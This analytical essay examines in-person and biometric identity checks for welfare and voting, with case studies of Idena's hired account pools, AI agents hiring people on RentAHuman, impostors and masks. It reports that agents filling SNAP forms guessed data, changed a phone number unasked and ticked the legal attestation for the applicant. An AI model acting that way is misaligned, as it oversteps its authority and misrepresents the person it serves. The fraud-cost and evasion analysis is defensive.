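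Regulators have objected mainly to how World obtained people's consent. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data in May 2025 because it had used its cryptocurrency to induce people to take part, and that the Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order that October for similar reasons. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner instead called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project.

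A government would face the problem of consent even if it offered no cryptocurrency. Making a monthly payment conditional on an iris scan would put more pressure on a poor person to agree than offering a few tokens. Because a ticked consent box would not be enough, the government would need a law that authorizes the scan, limits it and gives people a way to complain.

World argues in a white paper that private proof of humanness would make it easier to distribute benefits in a world with advanced AI, and that government digital identity cannot serve this purpose. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* contrasts this with the view of Phil Windley, an identity specialist, that portable credentials need a publicly governed legal foundation. Windley seems to be right about welfare. An iris code shows that a claimant is new to World's network, but the county would still have to find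 out where she lives.

### How long one visit should count

World's product for Zoom shows the problem on a small scale. It compares the face image from the Orb, a live selfie and frames from the call, and if they match, it puts a "Human" badge on the participant's picture. According to Torpey, one check keeps the badge on the account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. In principle, a generated likeness could take over the account during that time and keep the badge.

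For a public benefit, a longer interval between renewals is more convenient but allows more misuse. Suppose Cheongyang put the right to its monthly payment on residents' phones and required a visit to renew it. As before, assume that each trip costs 20,000 won and that a resident has a 2% chance of being unable to make it. Somebody else might start using a credential without permission, for example because they stole the phone or because the owner moved away and left it with a cousin. If this happens on a random day, the credential keeps working for half the interval on average.

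| | One visit a year | One visit a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all residents' trips per year | 487 million won | 5.8 billion won |
| That cost as a share of payments | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| Average life of a stray credential | 6 months | About 2 weeks |
| Average loss from each one | 900,000 won | 75,000 won |
| Residents who miss at least one visit in a year | 2% | 22% |

Monthly visits would cost residents an extra 5.4 billion won a year and save 825,000 won on each stray credential, so they would be worthwhile only if about 6,500 credentials, more than a quarter of the total, went astray every year. Yearly visits look much better for this program, perhaps with a few surprise checks.

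If a missed visit stops payments until the next scheduled one, honest residents lose an average of 36,000 won a year under either schedule. But under the yearly schedule a few people lose 1.8 million won each, while under the monthly one many lose 150,000 won at a time. Allowing late renewals would reduce both losses.

Expiry dates give little protection when a benefit is paid all at once. A thief with a student's credential could take out a $10,000 loan in a day, so the college needs to check the student just before it pays. Short lifetimes also don't stop a willing holder from renewing in person every month and handing the credential over again. In Idena, an online network that verified its members, "puppeteers" paid people to do roughly this (*The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, 2024).

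An issuer could ask for a selfie between visits and compare it with the picture it took in person, as World does. That picture is more trustworthy than a photograph of a driving licence because the issuer took it. The selfie has the weaknesses of other remote checks, but a thief would have to beat it repeatedly to keep collecting benefits.

### Agents that act for an entitled person

A holder may also want software to use her credential for her. Adler and colleagues count this among the main uses of personhood credentials, because a website could distinguish an assistant working for an accountable person from one that nobody is accountable for. If the assistant misbehaves, the site can suspend the credential it used.

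World released a toolkit called AgentKit in 2026. It lets a verified person delegate her World ID cryptographically to an AI agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. She links the agent, which can be a product such as Claude Code or Codex, with a key she generates herself (Unchained, *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*). A site can then count the people behind the agents and give one share to someone who runs ten. According to EconoTimes, World argues that such limits will matter more as agents multiply while the number of humans stays finite.

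Such a proof shows that a person is behind the agent, but not that she approved what it is doing. Axios reports that World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to show that a human approved particular actions. Common standards are further off. *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), a draft for the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, notes that existing identity systems keep no lasting record of who authorized an agent or how far its authority extends. A task force at the Decentralized Identity Foundation had produced only first drafts of its work on delegated authority.

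AI agents might help people claim benefits they are entitled to. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes an informal test of two products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on the online forms for food stamps (SNAP) in California and Florida. Staff at Propel, which makes software for people who receive food aid, invented an applicant, Jane Smith, who lived alone with no income, $5,000 in the bank and a rent of $1,000. They told the agents to fill in the form without submitting it.

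Both agents found the right website and program and got most of Jane's details right. Claude noticed that the balance on a bank statement did not match the form. But neither finished within an hour without help, and both guessed when they lacked information. Jane's phone number had too many digits, and both agents cut it to ten without asking her. ChatGPT wrote that she had no Social Security number and would supply it later, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked the box confirming that she had read the legal statement.

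The test covered two forms and one fictional woman, and newer agents would probably make fewer mistakes. The ticked box is more worrying than the phone number because a more capable agent might tick it just as readily. Propel notes that a name, an address and a signature are enough for a valid food-stamp application, so the signature is the main thing the law requires of her.

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* distinguishes three roles. Assisters help with forms and carry no legal liability, preparers are liable for what they submit, and representatives act fully in the applicant's place. AI agents cannot bear liability under current US law, so Propel would allow them to act only as assisters. The agent should disclose that it is software, and the applicant should review every answer that affects her eligibility and see the full legal text before anyone ticks the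 box agreeing to it.

Propel also cites TurboTax as a cautionary example. In 2015 the tax program began faxing food-stamp applications for its users and named its maker, Intuit, as their authorized representative. States received forms containing only special characters, and Intuit soon shut the feature down. But when pandemic protections ended, 17 million people lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for procedural reasons. Many of them might have kept it if a patient assistant had filled in the renewal form.

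These rules fit well with an in-person check. A claimant could visit the office once a year, receive her credential and let an agent file the monthly paperwork under a narrow, labelled permission that she can cancel. The office would know that she exists, and she would avoid most of the forms.

### Why an agent might claim but not vote

Whether Jane Smith qualifies for food stamps depends on facts such as her rent and income. If an agent reports them correctly, she gets the same result as if she had applied herself, and the money is still hers. If it reports them incorrectly, the office can check the form against other records, and she can appeal. Food-stamp rules already let a person appoint a human representative to help with a claim.

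A vote is supposed to record the voter's own choice. If an agent picks the candidate, there are no facts to check the choice against, and because the ballot is secret, nobody can find and correct a mistake after the count. The errors would also go in the same direction. TurboTax's errors were just as uniform, but the states could see them. If a million voters used the same model and it shifted 1% of them towards one party, that party would gain 10,000 votes that nobody had decided to give it.

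An agent that knows a person's views well would probably vote more faithfully than some voters would on thirty local measures they haven't read. But the agent can explain the measures and leave the choice to the voter, which keeps most of the advantage. The case for letting an agent vote is stronger for people who cannot mark a ballot themselves and already depend on a helper.

A personhood credential cannot ensure that a voter, rather than her AI agent, casts her vote online, because the voting system would receive the same valid proof either way.

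## Hired, coerced and corrupt humans

The operator of an AI agent can send a person to the welfare office, so a presence rule depends on premise 4, that the person who attends also controls what they obtain. This premise can fail in three ways.

A person who lends her identity attends as herself, then hands over her card, her password or the money because someone has paid, misled or threatened her. An impostor attends under another person's name. A bribed official records a visit that nobody made, so the agent doesn't need anyone to attend.

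Impostors, people who lend their identity to an agent, and corrupt officials each call for a different defence. Comparing faces can catch an impostor but not a lender, because the lender's face matches her record. If the office keeps a good register, though, she can lend her identity only once. An impostor who passes the face check can come back under another name. A corrupt official can approve both impostors and lenders, or invent claimants.

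### How Idena's users lost control of their accounts

The best-documented case of lending comes from Idena, an online network that tried to give each person one account, one vote and one equal share of its digital currency. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022.

To get and keep an account, people had to pass a short test every one to three weeks, which everyone worldwide took at the same moment. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Other participants had made the puzzles, each a set of photographs that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Anyone who kept missing or failing the test lost the account.

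The design did well on humanness and uniqueness. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots created accounts in the period they studied, though they expect newer AI models to challenge the puzzles. Because all accounts were tested at the same time, one person could rarely keep more than one going. The researchers estimate from anecdotal evidence that unusually quick people could keep two or three at most.

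Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, which the owner could withdraw at any time, but doing so closed the account. A seller who still had the secret key could therefore take the locked money after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

People who wanted many Idena accounts paid others to keep taking the tests. Groups of accounts began sending their earnings to a single address at the same time and getting nothing back. Modified copies of Idena's software began hiding the secret keys from the people taking the tests. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took part, or found others to take part, for payment in local currency.

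Each round took 15 to 30 minutes and earned an account between $1.60 and $98, depending on the currency's price, with a median of $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median wages at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators worked. An operator could pay well above those wages and still keep most of the reward. Nobody knows what the participants received. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether he paid them or they thought they were playing a game.

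Idena put a watermark with its web address on the puzzles to warn people, but the pools kept growing. Very few participants worked out what they had. One participant seems to have found the secret key and taken the pool's money, and the operator complained of theft.

In March 2021 Idena stopped trying to suppress the pools and let accounts join them openly. One computer could then serve a whole pool, which made pools visible and cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%.

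The researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts joined or closed at the same moment or one right after another, which suggests that one person held many people's keys. By tracing transfers between pools, they grouped the 31 pools into 23 separate entities. In May 2022 those 23, fewer than 0.6% of all the entities in the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

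The transactions are good evidence that operators held the keys, but weaker evidence that the participants didn't understand the deal. Some may have been happy to let an operator deal with the software. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most were not informed customers, because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from clients. The Russian and Indonesian operators, who had about 14% of the accounts between them, admitted paying people. For the other pools, the argument depends mostly on the lack of advertising and complaints. The researchers also left out 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts, so the 40% may be too low.

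Two of the three authors hold Idena's currency, and one of them, Nikulin, is a founder. The finding about pools is embarrassing for Idena, so they had little reason to invent it. The claim that the puzzles kept every bot out deserves more caution because it makes the network look good.

Idena tested people online rather than in person, so its participants didn't have to travel or show their faces. They also didn't have to break an enforced law. An official at a hall would probably have noticed a group of children arriving with one adult, but the journey alone might not have stopped the operators. If each round had required a four-hour trip, an operator paying median wages would have spent about $3 a person in Indonesia and $9 in Russia, plus fares. The operator could still have made money at the median reward of $14, though not when the reward fell to $2.

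Idena protected its votes by giving each pool one vote, however many accounts it had. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts therefore held 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Independent users held 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes, so they could change the rules. A welfare office can't copy this rule, because a family of five that shares one helper is still entitled to five payments.

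### Selling a credential outright

Few networks have anything like Idena's locked deposits, and without such a safeguard people can simply sell their accounts. In 2023 sellers on Chinese social media were offering verified World accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, according to reports that Ohlhaver and colleagues cite. World is a project that verifies people by scanning their irises. One report put the price at $30 at one point. Ohlhaver and colleagues treat open trading as a sign that a network has few protections, and they expect buyers to start paying for people's time once accounts become hard to sell.

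Letting people replace a credential weakens a sale in much the same way as Idena's deposit did. If a woman can return to the office, cancel the card she sold and get a new one, the buyer has paid for a card she can disable. Replacement also helps people whose cards were taken by force. World's designers planned to let people replace their credentials by returning for another scan, but the feature did not exist when the researchers checked at the end of 2023.

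Cryptographers have proposed that a credential should prove its holder has free use of the secret key, so that she can't make a binding promise to a buyer. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that such a proof shows somebody has full use of the key, but not that this is the person to whom the network issued it. Idena's operators, who often held the keys from the start, could have passed the test.

### A marketplace where software hires people

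Idena's operators had to recruit people themselves, but AI agents can hire people through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. The agents search profiles, post tasks and pay for the work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels built for software and the other 204 through the ordinary website. The median pay was $25 per worker.

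The 32.7% is a rough guide to how many listings came from AI, because a person can post through a software channel and a program can operate the ordinary website. One account posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but the researchers couldn't rule out a person behind any of the agents.

Some agents' listings required a person to be in a particular place. An account called Clawdia, for example, asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. An agent could post a similar listing to hire someone to take papers to a welfare office and claim benefits.

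Mehta and Deshkumar found four listings that sought an identity proxy, at a median of $60 an hour. The most explicit offered an English speaker $1,800 for about 30 hours of posing as someone else in job interviews and daily team calls. It came through the ordinary website, so a person may well have written it. The work was online, so the $60 is what a few posters offered for impersonating someone on a screen. An in-person impostor would probably want more, because he could be arrested on the spot.

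Another listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. The researchers liken this to recruiting money mules. Five others offered a few dollars to people who registered on financial or cryptocurrency sites through the poster's link and passed the identity check.

The sample is small and covers 14 days on a new site, with more than half of the listings from its first week. The study's figures also disagree in places. It sorts 35 listings into six classes of abuse, but counts 51 abusive listings when it tests screening rules. It reports in one place that 0.8% of the advertised places had been filled, but its totals elsewhere imply about 2.4%. Both figures are low, so the listings are better evidence of what people wanted to buy than of what they got.

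The site could refuse such listings. Seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to talk on another app, caught 51 abusive listings with one false alarm. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would do worse on new ones, especially once posters learned which words to avoid.

In March RentAHuman had about 590,000 workers and 11,300 active listings, and a founder said that people had completed about 5,500 jobs (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). Users complained of scams and said it was almost impossible to get hired. The company joined the start-up programme Y Combinator in the spring. It has a team of three and has used the site to collect data for robotics companies and to run an experimental laundromat managed by AI (Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*). The site was still operating in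 early December, when it advertised more than 787,000 profiles and invited customers to "choose who represents you on the ground".

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary from July, points out that an agent could split a crime into small errands and give each to a stranger who never sees the whole plan. This would work well for spying on someone but less well for impersonation, because the hired person has to knowingly give a false name. A request to lend one's own identity is easier to disguise. "Register at this office, collect the card and post it to us" may sound like an ordinary job to someone who has never heard of the benefit.

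### Impostors at test centres

Driving tests in Britain already require people to appear in person. Examiners check identity documents at the start of every practical test, according to *Driving Tests*, a parliamentary answer by the transport minister Lightwood (2025). Candidates must also show their faces so that staff can compare them with their photo identification.

Some learner drivers still send impostors to take their tests. In the year to September 2025, officials recorded 1,084 cases of impersonation at theory tests and 647 at practical tests (The Independent's *The bizarre ways learners are cheating on driving tests as cases spike*). Another 1,113 cases involved technology, such as a hidden earpiece connected to a phone. The total of 2,844 was up 47% in a year. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the tests, attributes the rise to both more cheating and better detection.

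Recorded impersonation is rare. DVSA says it provided 1.96 million car driving tests in 2024–25, so there was about one recorded impostor for every 3,000 practical tests, though the two figures cover slightly different twelve-month periods. IoTA's *DVSA publishes its annual report for 2025/26* (2026) reports almost 2.2 million tests for the following year, which would make the ratio one in 3,400. These figures leave out successful impostors, so we can't use them to work out what share the face check catches.

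Hiring an impostor for a driving test costs much more than hiring someone on RentAHuman. A Cardiff court heard that impersonators could earn up to £2,000 for passing a test, according to The Independent. That fee also covers the ability to pass, which a benefit claim doesn't require. The defendant, who admitted impersonating learners at theory tests 12 times, got eight months in prison. Another man, who had repeatedly used an impostor or an earpiece, got two years, and a woman who tried to take one practical test for somebody else got a suspended sentence.

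According to Parpworth's *Driven to deceit?*, these cases count as fraud by false representation, and courts often imprison even first-time offenders. But the agency reported only 96 prosecutions in 2024–25, or one for every 30 recorded cases, though one prosecution can cover several cases.

Institutions that have tried both methods may still prefer attendance. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body for accountants, moved its scheduled exams back into exam centres from March 2026, except in countries where it has no centre (ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*). It still offers one diploma, in sustainability, remotely everywhere. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said online safeguards could no longer keep up with cheating, particularly with AI (Scottish Financial News, *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*).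 She acknowledged that people also cheat in person (Starling Insights).

Requiring people to attend in person protects an exam better than it protects a benefit. Once an accountancy student has written her answers in front of an invigilator, she has nothing to hand over to anyone else, but a claimant leaves the welfare office with a card that somebody else can use for a year.

### Bribed officials

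There appears to be no good count of how often officials record visits that never took place. The driving-test figures cover candidates who cheat but not examiners who take bribes. Ford, who proposed pseudonym parties, and the US standards body NIST both warn about corrupt staff, but neither measures the problem.

Bribing an official could be cheaper than hiring claimants. Suppose a clerk who sees 16 people a day adds one invented visit, which few colleagues would notice. That makes 230 false claimants over 230 working days. If a fraudster pays her $50 for each one and the benefit is $1,500 per person, he spends $11,500 and collects $345,000. He doesn't need anyone to travel, and he could use software to invent the names, papers and photographs.

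Random rechecks work well against a bribed clerk who registers invented claimants. Suppose auditors pick 2% of claimants at random and ask them to come to a different office. Invented claimants can't turn up, so the fraud escapes only if none of them is picked. With 230 invented claimants, the chance of that is about 1%. Ford's secret lottery of witnesses at pseudonym parties relies on the same principle. Honest claimants whom the auditors pick have to make a second trip, and some may be unable to. The auditors must also be independent of the clerk, since a fraudster who can bribe both can defeat the recheck.

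Rechecks do little about lenders, who can come back. A recheck might expose an impostor if the second official looks more carefully at his face, but he can return with the same papers and the same chance of success.

### What a hired claimant costs

If software can file a claim for $1, a fraudster seeking a $1,500 benefit breaks even when 0.07% of claims succeed. If the fraudster instead pays someone $60 an hour to spend four hours travelling and queuing, each attempt costs $240, and 16% must succeed to break even. Few cheap forgeries would get past a careful clerk that often, though a practised impostor might.

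The next table shows how the threshold moves. Apart from the $60 and $25, which are RentAHuman's median prices, the costs are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Cost to the fraudster | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| One visit, four hours at $60 | $240 | 16% |
| One visit as a $25 errand | $25 | 1.7% |
| One person claims under 16 names in an eight-hour day, with no deduplication | $30 a claim | 2% |
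| Two visits, with half the money after each, and the second always succeeds | $240 a visit | 19% |
| The same, but the second is as risky as the first | $240 a visit | 32% |
| A visit every month for $125 | $240 a visit | Never worthwhile |
| One visit, with a 1% risk of eight months in prison | $1,080 | 72% |

Deduplication matters mainly because it stops a fraudster from spreading the cost of one hired person over many names. Without it, someone hired to spend all day at the office costs $30 a claim, and a 2% success rate is enough to cover that. If software catches 98% of repeat claimants, the same person's second claim is worth at most $30 on average, so it makes no profit. The fraudster then has to find a new person for each claim, at $240 each.

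Repeated visits add less protection than the first, because an impostor who passes once may find it easier the next time. If the office photographed him at the first visit, he now matches its records better than the real person does. With two required visits, the fraud could therefore be profitable at a first-visit success rate as low as 19%. Monthly visits make it unprofitable if the impostor charges $240 per visit, because each visit brings in only $125. But if someone will go for $25, the fraudster again needs a success rate of only about 2% at the first visit. Honest claimants would also have to make the twelve trips.

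Penalties work through the price that an informed person asks. If w is the pay for the visit, q the chance of going to prison and J what prison would cost the person attending, the claim is worthwhile when

p × B > w + q × J,

where p is the chance of success and B the benefit. Someone who earns $60 an hour loses about $84,000 in eight months of full-time work. A 1% risk of that adds $840 to the $240, so the claim has to succeed 72% of the time. For someone who earns $15 an hour, the pay is $60 and the risk is worth $210, so the threshold is 18%. A person who doesn't know about the risk asks nothing extra for it. The penalty therefore deters least where the fraudster hires poor people who don't know the law.

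The calculation is less useful for lenders, who nearly always succeed at the desk, so the fraudster only has to consider what they charge. A woman who knows she is entitled to $1,500 has no reason to hand it over for $240, since she could make the same trip and keep all of it. The fraudster can profit when she doesn't know what the card is worth, needs cash today, is afraid, or would not qualify without the fraudster's help. The straw students, for example, got a share of student aid that they couldn't have obtained honestly.

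### Is it enough to make fraud expensive?

Supporters of an in-person rule can concede that premise 4 sometimes fails and still say that the rule works. A fraudster with 10,000 stolen names needs $10,000 to try them all online. To try them in person at $240 a visit, he needs $2.4 million, and if the office removes duplicates he also needs 10,000 people. Any of them could go to the police, as the roommate of one defendant in the ghost-student case did. If each has a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, there is a 63% chance that somebody in a ring of 100 does, and a 99% chance in a ring of 500. Idena's operators did not face this risk because there was nobody to report them to.

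A benefit office also has information about its claimants that Idena lacked. It can pay only into an account in the claimant's name, phone the claimant, and notice when 200 claimants give the same address. These checks would expose a large pool quickly. On this view, some lending and impersonation will always happen, as at driving tests, but one recorded impostor in 3,000 is tolerable.

Critics can answer that $240 is expensive only compared with a small benefit. If the visit could secure a $10,000 student loan, it would break even by succeeding 2.4% of the time. Even at the top British price for an impostor, more than $2,500, it would break even at a success rate of about one in four. A buyer who needs 3,000 votes in a close election might also consider $720,000 a fair price.

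Coercion is a harder problem than hired labour, because it may cost the organizer almost nothing. An employer who keeps his workers' passports, or a man who controls his elderly parents' money, can take them to the office and collect their cards afterwards. An in-person rule may even give such people more power over those who can't travel without them.

Ohlhaver and colleagues object more generally that any scheme that pays people equally for proving they are unique gives informed people a reason to control uninformed ones, and that warnings won't work on people who can't read them or don't care. They also think banning pools would be a mistake, because helpful arrangements and exploitative ones differ only by degree, and telling them apart would take total surveillance. They prefer many overlapping communities, and voting rules that give more weight to proposals on which usually opposed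 groups agree.

That may suit an online network deciding on its own rules, but it doesn't help much with welfare, where it matters whether this woman received her money. The objection is strongest against anonymous credentials, because unlinkability would hide one person's use of 500 of them. A program that knows its claimants' names can look for that pattern.

Making each false claim more expensive is probably enough to stop bulk claims on a modest benefit, provided the office recognizes people who come back and checks its own staff. It isn't enough to protect large single payments, where one success covers the cost of many failures, or to stop claims by people who attend under threat.

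A visit gives officials one chance to help someone who is being coerced. A clerk can see the person alone, ask who holds their card, cancel it and send the money somewhere else. But the clerk has to ask, and the person has to trust the clerk enough to answer while the coercer may be waiting outside. Some voting schemes go further and give people decoy credentials to hand to a coercer.

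## Could a robot, a mask or a video link pass for a person at the desk?

Premise 2 of the argument for presence was that software cannot put a human body in a room. An office that relies on this and has a clerk see each claimant alone is protected only if no machine can pass for a person across a desk and the clerk would notice someone using another person's name. In late 2026 the first condition looks safe, but the second does not.

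### Lifelike robots in late 2026

Several companies sell robots with artificial skin and moving faces, often as companions. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that such a robot "will always be loyal to you". The Chinese company UBTECH may have the most complete model, the UWORLD U1, a life-size humanoid with silicone skin and 88 joints. UBTECH takes orders at up to 990,000 yuan (about $145,000) and says the robot can converse, remember earlier meetings and interpret emotions, though much of this rests on the company's word (Parolari, *La ciencia ficción ya tiene lista de precios*, 2026).

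Moya, from the start-up DroidUp, can also walk. Tom's Guide's *Meet Moya, the AI that winks, smiles and walks* reports a "92% human-like gait", though it is unclear what the percentage measures. In *Moya*, Olivier (2026) finds the robot slightly disturbing and jokes about other humanoids that drop plates or think for ten minutes before opening a fridge.

Other makers build only part of a body. Realbotix, in Las Vegas, sells lifelike torsos for under $12,000, but they sit on a table and have essentially no arms. Thompson (2026), in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, expects robots that walk to cost consumers more for at least a few years. The Chinese start-up AheadForm sells a realistic head for $150,000. The head makes a lot of people uncomfortable, according to Spooky (2026), in *This $150,000 Eerily Realistic Humanoid Robot Head Is Making People Uncomfortable*.

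Speech is probably the easiest part of passing for a person, because language models already produce fluent answers. A robot also has to match its lips, eyes and hands to the words, and any slip matters more if the robot seems human. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner.

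There appears to be no published test in which people met a humanlike robot across a desk without knowing it was a robot. After a United Nations summit in Geneva exhibited a robot in a suit with a screen for a face, Wright (2026) judged in July that truly humanlike robots were still "a long, long way" off, in *Finally, a Robot Designed to Make Chatting With Mark Zuckerberg Feel Natural*. A company can also repeat a demonstration until it works, whereas a robot posing as a person would have to walk in, sit down, hand over papers and answer an unexpected question on the first attempt.

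### Cheap tests for a living body

Robots will improve, so an office might eventually want a test that does not depend on appearance. Several cheap tests of this kind would distinguish today's robots from people.

| Test | Why a machine would struggle | Whom it would embarrass or shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking hands | The skin has to be warm and move naturally over bone | People who avoid touch for religious or medical reasons, people with artificial hands |
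| A thermal camera | Motors and batteries give off heat in the wrong places | Few people, though some will object to being filmed |
| A walk-through metal detector | The robot is full of motors and wiring | People with implants or wheelchairs |
| A shared meal or a glass of water | The robot has to swallow convincingly | People who are fasting, use a feeding tube or have trouble swallowing |
| A pulse reading or a drop of blood | The robot needs something like a circulation | Anyone who wants to keep their health private |

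A thermal camera and a metal detector seem the least degrading, because nobody touches the claimant and many courts and airports already use similar equipment. A robot's maker could warm its skin, but hiding the metal would be harder. The medical tests are the strongest, but they would give a welfare office health information it has no reason to hold. A shared meal would suit an all-day meeting better than a desk, where it would be awkward to demand one.

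Suspecting people who are human does the greater harm to dignity. The Daily Dot's *'I Am Real Human'* (2026) describes a Chinese performer, Dalaotian, who deliberately moves like a robot and leaves passers-by unsure whether she is a person. Someone with Parkinson's disease or a paralysed face might get the same reaction without meaning to. If clerks in Cheongyang wrongly suspected one in every 1,000 claimants, 24 residents would have to prove they were human, and the county would probably catch no robots. For now an ordinary conversation is enough. If an office ever needs a test, it should apply it to everybody at the door, so that clerks don't choose whom to doubt.

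### An android or a hired person

The top UBTECH model costs $145,000, as much as 604 visits by a hired impostor at $240 each. A fraudster claiming $1,500 benefits would need 97 successful claims to recover that price, while one successful claim would pay for six visits by the impostor.

This comparison could change quickly if an android did pass. In an office that keeps no record of faces, it could claim 16 times a day under different names. That is 3,680 claims in its first working year, at about $39 each. A hired person who queues all day costs $30 a claim, so the machine would become cheaper after about 16 months, ignoring repairs and transport. An office that compares faces would stop both, unless the android's owner could change its face between visits. Police could not imprison the machine, although they might trace its buyer. With such androids, one party could own many bodies, so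 premise 3, that a verifier can count each person once, would fail along with premise 2. At present, the price hardly matters, because no machine on sale seems able to pass.

### Comparing a stranger with a photograph

A clerk should therefore expect impostors to be human, and people are bad at matching strangers to photographs. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day, with 34 students playing the applicants. Each student handed an officer a numbered card. When the officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photograph for ten seconds, either of that student or of the most similar-looking student available. The students didn't know which photograph would appear, so they couldn't give away a mismatch by looking nervous.

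The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Officers who had served longer did no better. On a standard test with pairs of photographs, the officers averaged 79%, against 81% for the general public. Some individuals made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

A clerk's real job is harder than this test in some ways. The photographs in the test were only days old, and the researchers had few students to choose a lookalike from, whereas a thief with hundreds of stolen cards can pick a close match. But a clerk can take longer than ten seconds, ask questions and examine the document.

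Impostors are also much rarer in real life than in the Sydney test, where half of the photographs showed the wrong person. Officials at British driving tests recorded about one impostor for every 3,000 practical tests. In *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021), people judged 100 pairs of faces, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches, and they accepted a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare. In the two larger experiments (704 and 1,462 participants), police officers, guards and bar staff who check documents for a living followed much the same pattern as everyone else. The researchers think people relax their standards when they rarely see a fake. That is understandable, because at a driving test centre a clerk with the Sydney error rate would challenge 180 honest people for every impostor, and would soon learn to give people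 the benefit of the doubt.

Years of checking identities don't seem to make people much better at it. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested 848 notaries, 67 bank employees and 35 students on 30 pairs of faces, and the three groups did about equally well. Papesh also describes a group of con artists who murdered a wealthy art dealer in Palm Springs. One of them then posed as the dealer in front of a notary, who accepted the impostor's identity document and witnessed a transfer of legal powers that let the group take about $200,000. But the notary had also taken the impostor's fingerprint for his journal, which eventually led to the conviction of six people.

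Much of the protection seems to come from the fingerprint, because comparing faces is barely enough to deter a fraudster. A hired impostor who costs $240 a visit has to succeed 16% of the time to break even on a $1,500 claim. If 14% succeed, as in Sydney, the average attempt brings in $210, so the fraudster loses only $30 a visit and would profit from a slightly better lookalike.

The risk of arrest adds much more to an impostor's expected losses. Suppose police prosecute one in 30 of the impostors whom clerks turn away, roughly the rate for recorded cheating at British driving tests, and each gets eight months in prison. An impostor would have a 2.9% chance of prison per visit. For someone who earns $60 an hour, that is an expected loss of about $2,400 in earnings, more than the whole benefit. An office that sends doubtful claimants home without questioning them gives up most of this deterrent.

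Offices can also make the face comparison more accurate. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognizers", people with an unusual natural gift for faces, scored 97% on a hard matching test, against 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. Choosing clerks by such a test would probably improve accuracy more than the short training course that most of the Sydney officers had taken. Offices could also use software. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that the best systems beat most people on high-quality images but struggle with poor ones. An office can control its own lighting and camera, so it should get good images.

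Somebody still has to judge the cases that the software flags. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* describes a test in which people checked lists of possible matches from a commercial program. Untrained participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists, and passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better. This weakens the case for large biometric registers. The estimate that a clerk could settle a false alarm in 15 minutes assumed that the clerk would get it right, and these results suggest that comparing faces isn't enough to ensure that. Officials would also need to check other records or fingerprints.

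### Silicone masks

An impostor who doesn't resemble the photograph can try wearing a silicone mask. Film-makers developed these to cover the whole head and neck and leave the wearer's own eyes visible. *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) describes a young Asian man who wore one to pass as an elderly white man, got through several identity checks at Hong Kong airport and boarded a flight to Canada. The crew found out only because he took the mask off during the flight and another passenger told them.

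For *Hyper-realistic face masks* (2017), Sanders, Ueda and colleagues seated a man on a bench at universities in York and Kyoto and asked passers-by about him. Of the 160 people who saw him in a realistic mask, from 5 or 20 metres away, two mentioned a mask without prompting. Another three did so when asked whether anything was unusual. When the researchers finally asked whether he was wearing a mask, 42.5% said he was, compared with 8.6% of those who had seen a real face.

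Robertson and colleagues tested a mask at closer range, the distance of a passport check. At the London Science Museum, 54 visitors compared a passport with a masked "traveller" seated two metres away, then filled in a questionnaire while he stayed in view. Only 13% said unprompted that he was wearing a mask, and 11% of the rest ticked "disguised" on a list of possible concerns. In all, 42 of the 54 missed the mask before the researchers told them about mask fraud. Even after being told, 10% decided that his face was real.

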